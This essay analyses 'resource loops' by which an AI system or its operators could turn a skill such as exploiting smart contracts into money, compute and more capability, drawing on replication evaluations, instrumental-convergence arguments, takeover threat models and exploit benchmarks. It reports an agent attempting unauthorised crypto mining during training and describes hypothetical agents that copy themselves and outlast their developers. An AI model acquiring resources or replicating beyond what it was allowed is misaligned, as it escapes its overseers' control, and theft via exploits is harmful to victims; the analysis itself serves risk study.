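# Compounding loops: how one strong AI capability could be turned into money, computing power and more capability

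## What a resource loop is and why it matters

A resource loop is a cycle in which an AI capability brings in money, the money buys computing power, and the computing power adds capability. The idea comes up in arguments about how an AI system, or the people who control it, could turn skill at a single task into much broader power.

Suppose an AI system is very good at finding flaws in software and at little else. It finds one in a program that holds cryptocurrency, and the person running the system uses it to steal coins worth $100,000. Stolen coins are hard to spend, so the thief passes them through intermediaries and swaps them for ordinary money, losing perhaps half their value. The remaining $50,000 is spent renting GPUs (graphics processing units), the specialised chips that AI models run on. At $2 per chip per hour, it pays for 25,000 hours, or about 35 chips running continuously for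 a month. The thief uses them to run copies of the system that look for more flaws.

In this made-up example, whether the operation grows depends on how much the copies find. If their month of work brings in $150,000, the second turn starts bigger than the first. If it brings in $60,000, the operation shrinks with every turn, and if it brings in nothing, the first theft was a windfall, a one-off gain. The loop gain, meaning the resources that one unit of resources brings back after a full turn, is 1.5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. A loop grows only when its gain is above 1, and how fast it grows also depends on its cycle time, the time a full turn takes. The copies may also run out of worthwhile targets, which is an example of a capacity limit, a size beyond which a source of profit yields little more.

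### Four steps and three kinds of actor

The chain has four steps: earning, cashing out, buying compute and using it. Each is a conversion step, which exchanges one resource for the next with some loss and delay. The steps require quite different abilities. Skill at finding software flaws helps with earning and makes extra copies of the AI worth running, but it is not enough to open a bank account or persuade a cloud company to rent out a thousand chips. Some actors can skip a step. A business whose customers pay by bank transfer has nothing to cash out, and a hacker who takes over other people's computers gets compute without paying for it.

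Which steps are hard depends on who runs the loop. An AI system could run it without anyone directing the system or paying its bills. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this case in detail. The paper's hypothetical agent earns money online, pays for its own servers and copies itself to new machines, so it keeps running even if its developer loses interest. It has no legal identity, which makes ordinary banking difficult.

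People can also run the loop with an AI as their tool. A criminal gang or a state's hacking unit can show a passport, sign a contract or send someone to collect cash, though the police can arrest its members. A lawful company can run the loop openly. It routinely passes identity checks, and it can borrow or raise money from investors before it has earned any. AI developers already do something like this when they sell access to their models and spend the proceeds on chips.

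Whether an AI is acting alone or working for someone can be a matter of degree. Qu and colleagues sketch several arrangements for an agent that copies itself. Each copy might keep its own wallet and all its earnings, leaving the developer with nothing. All the copies might share one wallet with the developer, who could then stop them by withdrawing the funds. Or each copy might keep a private wallet and pass part of its surplus to the developer. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, which seems right because someone has to launch the agent, and most people would want something in return.

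### Compute and money

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" to mean all the hardware, software and infrastructure needed to develop and deploy AI. For a resource loop, it is enough to count GPUs or GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour.

Compute has two main uses. Training makes or improves a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference runs a finished model. The thief in the example bought inference, and so got more copies of the same system, none better at the job than the original. However, a model that spends more compute on a single answer often gives a better one, so the distinction is not absolute. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this technique on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

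It also matters whether the thief can get the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on rented chips without asking its developer. A closed model normally stays on servers that the developer or its partners control, and the developer can cut off a customer's access.

Cryptocurrency is digital money with no bank in charge. A network of computers records who owns it on a shared ledger. Whoever holds the secret key to a wallet controls what is in it, and Qu and colleagues point out that the network itself cannot disable a wallet. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose price follows a currency such as the dollar. This makes it easier to spend than other coins, but also easier to lose, because its issuer can usually freeze it. Exchanges are businesses that swap cryptocurrencies for each other or for ordinary money.

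Banks, most exchanges and some cloud providers check a customer's identity before doing business, a process known as "know your customer", or KYC. A chokepoint is a business that most transactions must pass through and that has the power to stop them. A permissionless service is open to anyone, without an account, an identity check or an operator's approval. Holding money in a permissionless system does not make the other services an agent needs permissionless. Qu and colleagues note that an agent with plenty of money can still depend on one host or one account tied to a verified identity, and that shutting down that host or account disables the agent regardless of its balance.

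### Why an AI system might want money and chips

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of many designs would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the standard example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. The robot would therefore have a reason to break into computers and rob banks, even though its goal involves neither computers nor money.

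In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalized this as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because those goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom's examples include acquiring resources and improving one's own intelligence. Extra compute could run a system faster and for longer. Even a system whose goal was to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to check and recheck the count, provided that this didn't require giving up anything it valued.

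Bostrom attached conditions to the thesis, one of which applies directly to resource loops. Agents without the technology to acquire resources cheaply, or to convert them into something useful, "may often find it not cost-effective" to invest in getting more. The same may be true of agents that compete with others of similar power. If the chess robot loses half its money at every exchange and its chips arrive a year late, it would probably do better to use the compute it already has for chess.

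The thesis is also an argument about ideal reasoners, not an observation about existing systems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the case for it intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and built a mathematical model to strengthen it. Observed behaviour offers a little support. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found an agent attempting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining during training. Miners are paid for computing work that keeps a ledger running, so mining turns compute directly into money. However, the agent attempted only this one conversion, which is far from completing a loop.

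None of this matters much when people or companies run the loop. They already want money, so the only open question is whether the chain works.

### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Researchers began to test the chain on real models in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a preliminary experiment by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. ARC combined GPT-4 with a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this agent, given a cloud server, a small amount of money and an account with a language model provider, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust, and found it ineffective.

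ARC's evaluation team, now the separate organisation METR, soon gave the ability a name and a definition. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, count a system as capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

- make money, for instance by freelance work or cybercrime;
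- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The first two items are the earning and buying steps of a resource loop, and the third is one way of using the compute. Cashing out is not a separate item. A system can also meet the definition without being able to escape by stealing its own weights from its developer. The threshold was meant to stay informative even after someone else had leaked or stolen the weights, and it was designed with both deliberate misuse and systems acting against their developers' wishes in mind.

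Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from existing models and gave them 12 tasks that they judged easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The tasks ranged from searching a file system for a password to setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a language model on a rented server and phishing a consenting student for login details. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent took more than a hundred actions on the phishing task with almost no human intervention, but it had researched a different person with the same name as the target.

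Those results are now old. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, describes 11 tests of skills that self-replication would need, such as passing an identity check at a financial service and buying compute from a cloud provider. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tests are simplified, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that point. It had also seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

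ARA requires less than a growing loop does. Qu and colleagues write the condition for a self-funding agent as E[R] ≥ C, meaning that its expected revenue R over some period must at least cover its operating cost C. That cost consists of running the model, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that exactly meets this condition can keep running indefinitely without growing. In April 2026, they saw limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions.

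### What is in dispute

People who accept all of the above still disagree about how far one strong skill can take its owner around the loop. If the loop runs fast and loses little at each step, a single superhuman skill may be enough to gain large-scale power. Otherwise, a system that is strong in only one area stays limited by the weakest step in the loop.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the usual source for the first view. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 8* summarises the relevant chapter, which describes six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. They include hacking, because it brings in money and hardware, and economic productivity. To count as a superpower, an ability must substantially exceed the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. But Bostrom thought that a system with some narrow skills could use them to produce others.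 A resource loop is an obvious way to do this, since the system could use money to hire people who have the missing skills, and compute to run or train models that have them.

In the discussion below the summary, readers argued about an AI that only trades shares. One feared that it could make trillions of dollars, which its owners could then spend on research into more general AI. Another replied that the world would shut down the stock markets before tolerating such dominance by a single actor. I find this hard to settle in the abstract, because it depends on how much money a source of profit yields before it runs out or somebody closes it.

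The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a different doubt in a review of the book, which the same post quotes. He argued that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to a human with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. This doubt applies to the last step of a resource loop, since the extra compute may make a system more intelligent without making it richer.

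A single slow step can also hold back a system that is very good at the others. A thief who can steal $1 billion but can turn only $10 million a month into working chips can expand only as fast as they get the chips. Current systems are uneven in roughly this way, and Bengio and colleagues call their abilities "jagged". According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), AI agents can do software tasks that would take humans weeks, but are significantly weaker where a task requires strategic judgment, stealth or a model of an adversary. Moving stolen money past investigators presumably requires all three. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the top models of 2025 did best at obtaining money and compute, but struggled to copy themselves onto that compute and keep access to it. A human partner could fill some of those gaps, so a model that gets stuck when acting alone may still be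 quite effective when a gang uses it.

A loop's speed also matters. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists hacking, gaining money and scaling up one's own capabilities among seven routes to power that could feed each other. A sceptical commenter replied that a fast takeover demands a level of perfection that no plan in history has reached, while a slow build-up leaves time for rival AI systems with other goals to appear. The time a loop has before anyone reacts varies a good deal. 80,000 Hours notes that when thieves took $624 million from the cryptocurrency network Ronin, nobody noticed for six days. Six days is a long time for software, but probably a short time to launder hundreds of millions of dollars and find chips to spend them on.

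## Loop gain and cycle time

To calculate a loop's gain, G, multiply the yields of its steps. For the thief in the earlier example, each stolen dollar becomes $0.50 of spendable money, and each spendable dollar rents half a GPU-hour. In the version where the operation grows, each GPU-hour then yields $6 in newly stolen coins ($150,000 from 25,000 hours). The gain is therefore

G = 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5.

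After n turns the operation has grown by a factor of Gⁿ. It has doubled once Gⁿ reaches 2, which takes ln 2 / ln G turns (ln is the natural logarithm). If T is the cycle time,

doubling time = T × ln 2 / ln G.

With a gain of 1.5, doubling takes 1.7 turns, which is about 51 days if a turn takes 30 days and about 308 days if it takes 180. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) applies an equivalent formula to AI systems that help build their successors. Ord calls the cycle time the "generation time", a term from the study of populations and epidemics.

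| Loop gain | 30-day cycle | 180-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | halves in 119 days | halves in 716 days |
| 1.1 | doubles in 218 days | doubles in 1,309 days |
| 1.5 | doubles in 51 days | doubles in 308 days |
| 3 | doubles in 19 days | doubles in 114 days |

Shortening the cycle time can greatly increase a loop's growth. In 360 days, a loop with a gain of 1.5 per turn and a 30-day cycle completes 12 turns and grows about 130-fold. With a 180-day cycle, it completes two turns and grows 2.25-fold. To match the faster loop, the slower one would need a gain of about 11 per turn.

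Because yields multiply, a given percentage loss reduces the gain equally at any step of the loop. Suppose exchanges and stablecoin issuers freeze an extra 44% of the stolen coins, which is a measured rate for real thefts. The gain falls from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.56 = 0.84, and the operation shrinks by half about every four turns. Leaving 44% of the rented GPUs idle instead would have the same effect. A loop with gain G stops growing once further losses reach 1 − 1/G, which is a third when G is 1.5 and two thirds when G is 3. Smaller losses still slow growth a great deal. Losing 27% would cut the gain from 1.5 to 1.1 and lengthen the doubling time from 51 days to 218.

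The cycle time is the sum of the delays at each step, so the slowest step matters most. If the theft takes 5 days, cashing out takes 10 and the copies run for 15, the cycle takes 30 days. If the thief must also wait 150 days for chips, it takes 180. Hacking five times faster would then cut the cycle only to 176 days. A well-organised thief could overlap some steps, for example by laundering the first coins while the copies are still searching, but would still have to wait for the chips to arrive before using them.

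### Diminishing returns

The gain is unlikely to stay constant. The copies will probably find the easiest flaws first, and two copies may find the same one. A simple way to model this is to let the resources after each turn be

R(next) = 3 × R^0.8,

where R is the current size of the operation in some convenient unit, such as $100,000. The exponent is an elasticity: 1% more resources going in brings about 0.8% more out. Starting from 1, the operation grows to 3, then 7.2, then 14.6. The gain drops each time, from 3 to 2.4 to 2.0. It reaches 1.5 when the operation is 32 units in size and 1 at 243 units, where growth stops. After ten turns the operation has reached 135.

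Somebody who wanted profit would stop expanding at about 80 units. Beyond that, each extra unit brings back less than one unit, even though the operation as a whole still makes money. An AI system or a government that wanted size for its own sake might carry on to 243.

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to the exponent, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would lift the ceiling from 243 to 59,049. Losses also matter. If the thief loses 44% each turn, the 3 in the formula becomes 1.68 and the ceiling drops from 243 to about 13. The loop still grows at first, so a loss that seems survivable in the early turns can determine the operation's maximum size.

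Elasticities multiply along the chain, just as yields do. If each of four steps has an elasticity of 0.9, the whole turn has an elasticity of 0.66, and the ceiling in this example falls to 24. Mild diminishing returns at every step can therefore hold a loop back as much as one severe bottleneck. These numbers are invented, but they show why a few good turns are weak evidence of how large an operation will eventually become. Ord similarly argues, about AI progress, that returns over a limited period can't show whether a process will explode.

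### Rented and owned chips

The thief has been renting GPUs, so each turn of the loop uses up the compute bought with money from the last one. Owned chips accumulate, though they wear out and become obsolete.

Suppose the thief buys chips at $30,000 each and pays $0.50 an hour to house and power each one. Each GPU-hour still brings in $6 in coins, or $3 after cashing out. An owned chip earns $2.50 an hour after running costs, or $1,800 in a 30-day month, which is 6% of its price. If the stock of chips loses 2% a month to failures and ageing, it grows by 4% a month and doubles in about 18 months. Renting doubles the operation in 51 days, because a month's rent is only about a twentieth of the price of a chip. Renting is therefore the better choice for anyone confident of a high income per GPU-hour.

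However, an owner with these costs breaks even at about $1.33 an hour after losses, while a renter needs at least $2. If 44% of the coins are frozen, income falls to $1.68 an hour. The rented loop then shrinks by 16% a turn, while the owned one still grows but takes seven years to double.

Chips that last also protect against bad luck, which matters because thefts are irregular. If each turn is equally likely to multiply the thief's money by 2.8 or by 0.2, the average gain is 1.5, but one good turn and one bad turn together leave only 2.8 × 0.2 = 0.56 of the original sum. A thief who stakes everything on each turn will therefore usually go broke. Holding money back reduces this risk but also slows growth, so an irregular loop grows more slowly than its average gain suggests.

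Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, write the growth of capital as

dK/dt = rK^ζ − δK − χ.

K is the stock of capital, r the rate of reinvestment, δ the rate at which capital wears out and χ the cost of deploying the AI. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets the returns to scale. The chip owner's case has ζ = 1, r = 6% a month, δ = 2% and no separate deployment cost. If ζ is below 1, as it is for a thief who finds each extra coin harder to steal, capital eventually levels off because wear catches up with new purchases. Jafari and colleagues show that the capital loop can run away, growing toward infinity in a finite time, only if ζ is above 1 and the process starts above a critical level.

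### Why a windfall is not a gain

A big theft gives a loop a larger starting stock but does not by itself change what happens to each dollar as it goes through the loop. If the gain is 0.84, a windfall of $100 million shrinks to about $12 million after 12 turns. Under the formula with diminishing returns, an operation that starts with 1,000 units shrinks to 754, then 601, and keeps falling towards 243, the same level that a small operation grows to.

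A windfall could still do harm. With a gain of 0.84, each turn is smaller than the last, but all the turns together add up to $100 million / (1 − 0.84) = $625 million. That could buy a lot of compute, and some plans need only one large purchase.

If the gain is above 1, a windfall gives an operation a head start, which saves more time the slower the loop is. At a gain of 1.5, an operation that begins with $100 million instead of $100,000 skips about 17 turns. That saves about 17 months if each cycle takes 30 days, and more than eight years if each takes 180 days.

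Fixed costs create an exception. Suppose the chip owner also spends $40,000 a month on staff and false identities, however many chips there are. The stock then grows only if it is worth more than $1 million, the point at which growth of 4% a month covers these costs. Below that it shrinks, so one large theft could turn a failing operation into a growing one. A lawful start-up is in a similar position before its first funding round.

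### When growth speeds up

Researchers studying AI progress often start by asking a different question, whether growth will accelerate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI development as a network of quantities connected by arrows, with an elasticity on each arrow. It multiplies the elasticities along each loop and adds the products. If the total is above 1, growth accelerates even without more researchers or chips from outside. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, growth continues, but its percentage rate falls.

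The main quantity in the model is algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. It feeds back on itself in two ways. Directly, past improvements make the next one easier or harder to find. Indirectly, more efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find further improvements. If the direct effect had an elasticity of 0.4, and the two steps of the indirect effect had elasticities of 2 and 0.2, the total would be 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is too low for progress to accelerate.

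Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, as companies have added staff and chips. For progress to sustain itself, a year's gain in capability would have to triple research effort without more staff or chips. Each of the seven points would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

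The measured figure is about 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, and coding faster does not speed up research by the same amount. But the return seems to have been rising over this period, so the current figure may be higher than the 9% average.

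The 15% threshold also depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency triples each year. The paper also cites an estimate of tenfold growth, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed, putting the measured 9% above it. Growth of 2.5-fold a year, which the paper cites as well, would raise the threshold to about 18%. I don't think the calibration can show whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

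Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. For progress to become self-sustaining in this model, two kinds of progress must each have a return above 1: automation, where AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, and efficiency, where each unit of compute supplies more AI research labour. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for automation and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency only just passes. Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of simulations that allow for the uncertainty. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

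The two results are compatible because Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI's current contribution is large enough, while Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would eventually make it so.

These thresholds test for acceleration, which is a different condition from G > 1. The loop R(next) = 3 × R^0.8 starts with a gain of 3, so it grows fast, but its elasticity is 0.8 throughout, so it fails the test. A loop with a steady gain of 1.5 grows exponentially and has an elasticity of 1, exactly at the threshold. Falling below the threshold doesn't make algorithmic efficiency shrink, because a company keeps its old discoveries when it makes new ones.

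The tests also detect different obstacles. If a thief loses 44% of the takings every turn, whatever their size, the elasticity doesn't change, but the gain may fall below 1. If the best targets run out, the elasticity falls, but the gain may stay high for several turns. The 9% figure is therefore not evidence that a thief or an AI company cannot grow by reinvesting.

### The loop through revenue

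Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include money. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more compute, which improves the AI. Output can mean the whole economy's production or a single AI company's revenue. The company version is a full resource loop, and they consider it self-evident that such loops already operate.

One version of the loop runs through training compute alone. Its strength is the percentage by which revenue rises with capability, multiplied by the percentage by which capability rises with training compute. If the product exceeds 1, growth accelerates even without the other loops. The estimated response of capability to training compute is the same 6.5 that produced the 15% threshold. For the product to reach 1, each point on the capability index would therefore have to raise revenue by about 15%, or roughly tenfold over 16 points.

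Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, and has grown faster at Anthropic. But nobody has separated the growth due to better models from the growth due to new customers discovering existing models. The calculation also assumes that 1% more revenue buys 1% more new compute, which would fail if the company's own purchases drove up the price of chips. Investors have so far paid for more of the companies' spending than customers have, and they can keep a loop going for years while its gain from revenue alone is below 1.

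A rougher comparison comes from 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Leading AI companies have increased their compute three- to fourfold a year, while their revenue has grown four- to fivefold. If extra compute caused all of the extra revenue, the elasticity would be about 1.2. Better algorithms and a growing market presumably caused much of the revenue growth, so the true value is lower and could well be below 1.

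The same article describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and earns $20 or even $200 an hour doing the work of a human professional. Earning $20 for every $2 spent would be a gain of 10, and a business with a 30-day cycle could then double every nine days. It couldn't keep that up for long, because the world's production of AI chips doubles only about once a year. At such a high gain, growth depends much less on profitability than on the supply of chips.

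How fast an operation must grow to succeed can also depend on how fast the leaders grow. A criminal operation that doubles every 308 days grows about 2.3-fold a year, so it falls further behind companies whose compute grows 3.5-fold. Just to keep pace, it would need a gain of about 1.11 on a 30-day cycle, or 1.85 on a 180-day cycle. Falling behind doesn't matter if the operation only wants to do a fixed amount of damage, but a gain slightly above 1 is not enough if it wants to overpower its rivals.

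### Delays in software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, describes three loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used to build the next AI. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips. The report estimates the odds that each loop on its own would accelerate once AI and robots do all the work. These estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

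| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make the chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% |

The loops that are most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. In chip technology, for example, investment rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold, according to 80,000 Hours. That is nearly five doublings of computing power for every doubling of investment. But the gains took a whole industry four decades, and no single company could have bought them by reinvesting its profits.

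Developers can fine-tune an existing model or give it better tools in days, much faster than they can produce a new model. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put improved systems to work on research almost immediately, whereas hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. They also point out that a training run can take three months or more, which could limit progress even if each new model were a big improvement on the last.

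According to Ord, the length of these delays determines what kind of explosion is possible. If AI researchers doubled the speed of computers in two years and then, running twice as fast, did it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, they would fit infinitely many doublings into four years. Infinite growth in a finite time is impossible if the cycle can't get shorter than some minimum, however much each cycle contributes. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but it affects only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the possible improvements would soon run out. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

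Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortens the cycle, settle into exponential growth at a faster rate than before once the cycle stops shrinking, and then level off near some limit. A resource loop would probably follow the same pattern, with its minimum cycle time set by payments, deliveries and the time it takes to find something worth stealing or selling.

The combined effect of the fast and slow loops is harder to predict. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, where progress in one raises productivity in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation where all software research is automated but only 5% of the work in other sectors,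 growth heads toward infinity within six years. Judging each loop in isolation can therefore be misleading, because several weak loops can add up to a strong one. But six years is long compared with a hacker's loop, and the simulation covers an entire economy that puts its output back into research.

Tadepalli leaves compute out of the feedback loop, arguing that it is unlikely to respond in the short time a software explosion would take. This assumption is about the world's AI research as a whole, so a small actor could still rent more GPUs next week. But it suggests that a leading company, which already uses a large share of the available chips, could complete the software loop several times before it could turn money from the first cycle into new hardware.

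An outsider, such as a gang with an open-weight model, has fewer options. It can try to improve its software, but it has no chip factory, so it must accept the current price and delivery time of compute. Its main way to grow faster is to earn more per GPU-hour.

### What nobody has measured outside the AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on how much of AI companies' research spending goes to running models, and almost no evidence on how research effort responds to more capable AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such numbers, because much of the information exists only inside the companies. Ord suggests requiring them to report their cycle times as well.

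Better reporting by AI companies would reveal little about a criminal gang or an AI system acting alone, because those companies have investors, expert staff and long-term contracts for chips. Nobody has measured these actors' elasticity of income to compute, which is the 0.8 in the formula above. It may be close to 1 while there are plenty of targets and far lower once targets become scarce. It is also unclear how the share lost in cashing out changes as the sums get larger, how long a full turn of the loop takes, or how much an outsider could improve an open-weight model with a given amount of compute.

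Some of the other numbers are easier to find. For example, cloud companies publish rental prices, and investigators can trace stolen coins on public ledgers. If GPUs rent for $2 an hour, renting another one is profitable only if it brings in more than $2 an hour after all losses. A single successful theft is little evidence of how much another GPU would earn, since the first GPU may find a flaw worth millions and the thousandth may find nothing.

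## Turning a capability into money: hacking, trading and paid work

The first step of a resource loop turns compute into income. Its yield, the return on compute, is the money that comes in for each dollar spent running the AI. The thief in the earlier example had a return of 3 and needed at least 2 to make up for the losses in cashing out.

That thief was fictional, but researchers have tested real AI systems at hacking, trading and paid work. Hacking for money is an option only for criminals, some states and AI systems acting on their own. They can also trade or sell services, as lawful companies do.

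### Hacking

A software flaw is usually hard to price because its value depends on what an intruder does with it. Flaws in smart contracts are an exception. These contracts are programs on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, that hold and move money without human involvement. Researchers can copy the ledger, let an AI system attack the copy and count the coins a real thief would have taken.

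Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in a project for Anthropic, published in December 2025. They collected 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten AI models together robbed 207 of them in simulation, for $550 million. Some models' training data may have included accounts of these thefts, so the researchers looked separately at thefts from after that data ended. Three models together succeeded on 19 of those, for up to $4.6 million.

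As newer models came out, the sum that the best model could take from the 2025 contracts doubled about every 1.3 months over the year. Part of the improvement came from getting more money out of the same flaw. On one contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. But the set of contracts was fixed, so this growth has to stop once a model can fully exploit them all.

These totals also don't show what a thief would earn, because every contract in the set had a flaw. A real thief has to search through many sound contracts to find a flawed one. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, which cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two flaws worth a total of $3,694. The return on compute was 1.06, and the average profit per flaw was $109. If the thief then lost half the coins' value when cashing out, the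 loop gain would be 0.53.

GPT-5 is now an old model, and a current one would probably find more flaws for less money. Xiao and colleagues calculated that an attacker could get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same budget as six months earlier, because models were using fewer tokens (the chunks of text they read and write). Another improvement of that size would raise the return from 1.06 to about 3.6, which is enough for the loop to grow if there are still vulnerable contracts to exploit.

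However, the number of contracts is a tight limit. About 9.4 million contracts appeared on that blockchain over six months, but only 2,849 were recently traded tokens with public code and at least $1,000 available to trade against. That is about 475 new targets a month, which GPT-5 could check for $580. A thief with $100,000 to reinvest would have to search other blockchains, or older and larger contracts that others have already searched.

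Repeated attempts on the same contract help less each time. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, gave six models up to five attempts at each of 36 contracts that thieves had already robbed. On average, the second attempt raised the success rate by 9.7 percentage points and the fifth by only 2.8. All 432 runs cost $335 in total. At least one model succeeded on 26 of the contracts, for a combined $9.33 million, but $8.59 million of that came from one contract. The median was about $6,300.

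*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 541 past thefts. On a subset of 200, GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at an average cost of $2.39 per contract, and DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at $0.37. GPT-5.5's return was about 120,000 times its cost, but the researchers had told the models the location and type of each flaw. When the models had to find the flaws themselves, the best score was 37.5%, even though every contract had a flaw.

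The amounts the original thieves took were as uneven as the simulated ones. The median theft was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million, with one theft of $513 million making up almost half the total. A hacking operation might therefore lose money for a long time before one find covers all its costs, and such irregular income slows a loop's growth.

### How defenders and rivals reduce the yield

Gervais and Zhou also modelled what happens when attackers and defenders have the same AI tools. An attacker's expected profit from checking one contract is

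ρV/2 − c,

where ρ is the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, V the average sum at stake and c the cost of the check. The division by 2 reflects their assumption that each side gets to a flaw first half the time. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw and a check costs $3, the attacker breaks even when V is $6,000. A defender who earns a reward of 10% of the money at risk breaks even only at $60,000. Gervais and Zhou conclude that widespread use of such tools could favour attackers.

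By the same reasoning, the margin on the 2,849 recent contracts was thin. With no competition, GPT-5 needed flaws worth $1,738 on average to break even, and the two it found averaged $1,847. One equally good rival would halve the expected takings, cutting the return from $1.06 to $0.53 per dollar spent, before counting any cost of cashing out.

The AI had rivals, and a flaw is worth little to anyone else once somebody has emptied the contract. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money at risk from the first flaw, an anonymous hacker recovered it and returned it to its owners. Four days after the AI found the second flaw, a thief discovered it independently and took about $1,000.

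The comparison with reward hunters also overstates the attackers' advantage. A project that checks its own contract protects the full sum, while a reward hunter earns only a tenth of it. On Gervais and Zhou's numbers, a $3 check is worthwhile if more than $3,000 will be at stake. Many projects already spend far more than that on security. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) describes paid reviews by security firms and contests in which independent auditors race to find flaws before a contract goes live, though costly thefts remain common. If cheap AI checks before launch made flaws ten times rarer, an attacker would need an average prize of $60,000 to break even.

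Fixing a contract after launch is harder. Owners could have changed only 153 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench, and no model repaired more than a quarter of those that Huang and colleagues tested. Some contracts also have no one maintaining them. When Xiao and colleagues tried to contact the developers of two flawed contracts, they got no reply about one and found no way to reach the developer of the other. As defenders adopt AI, thieves may be left mostly with neglected contracts, which probably hold less money.

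Speed matters for both attackers and defenders. Gervais and Zhou replayed old blockchain data for 19 flaws and found that about half had existed for more than 24 days before a thief used them. They estimated that their best model had a 46.5% chance of producing a working exploit before the real thief attacked if it started as soon as the flaw appeared. The chance fell to 27% if it started a day later and 21% if it started a week later. The paper's abstract reports a steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but only the second range accounts for the chance that the model fails to find an exploit.

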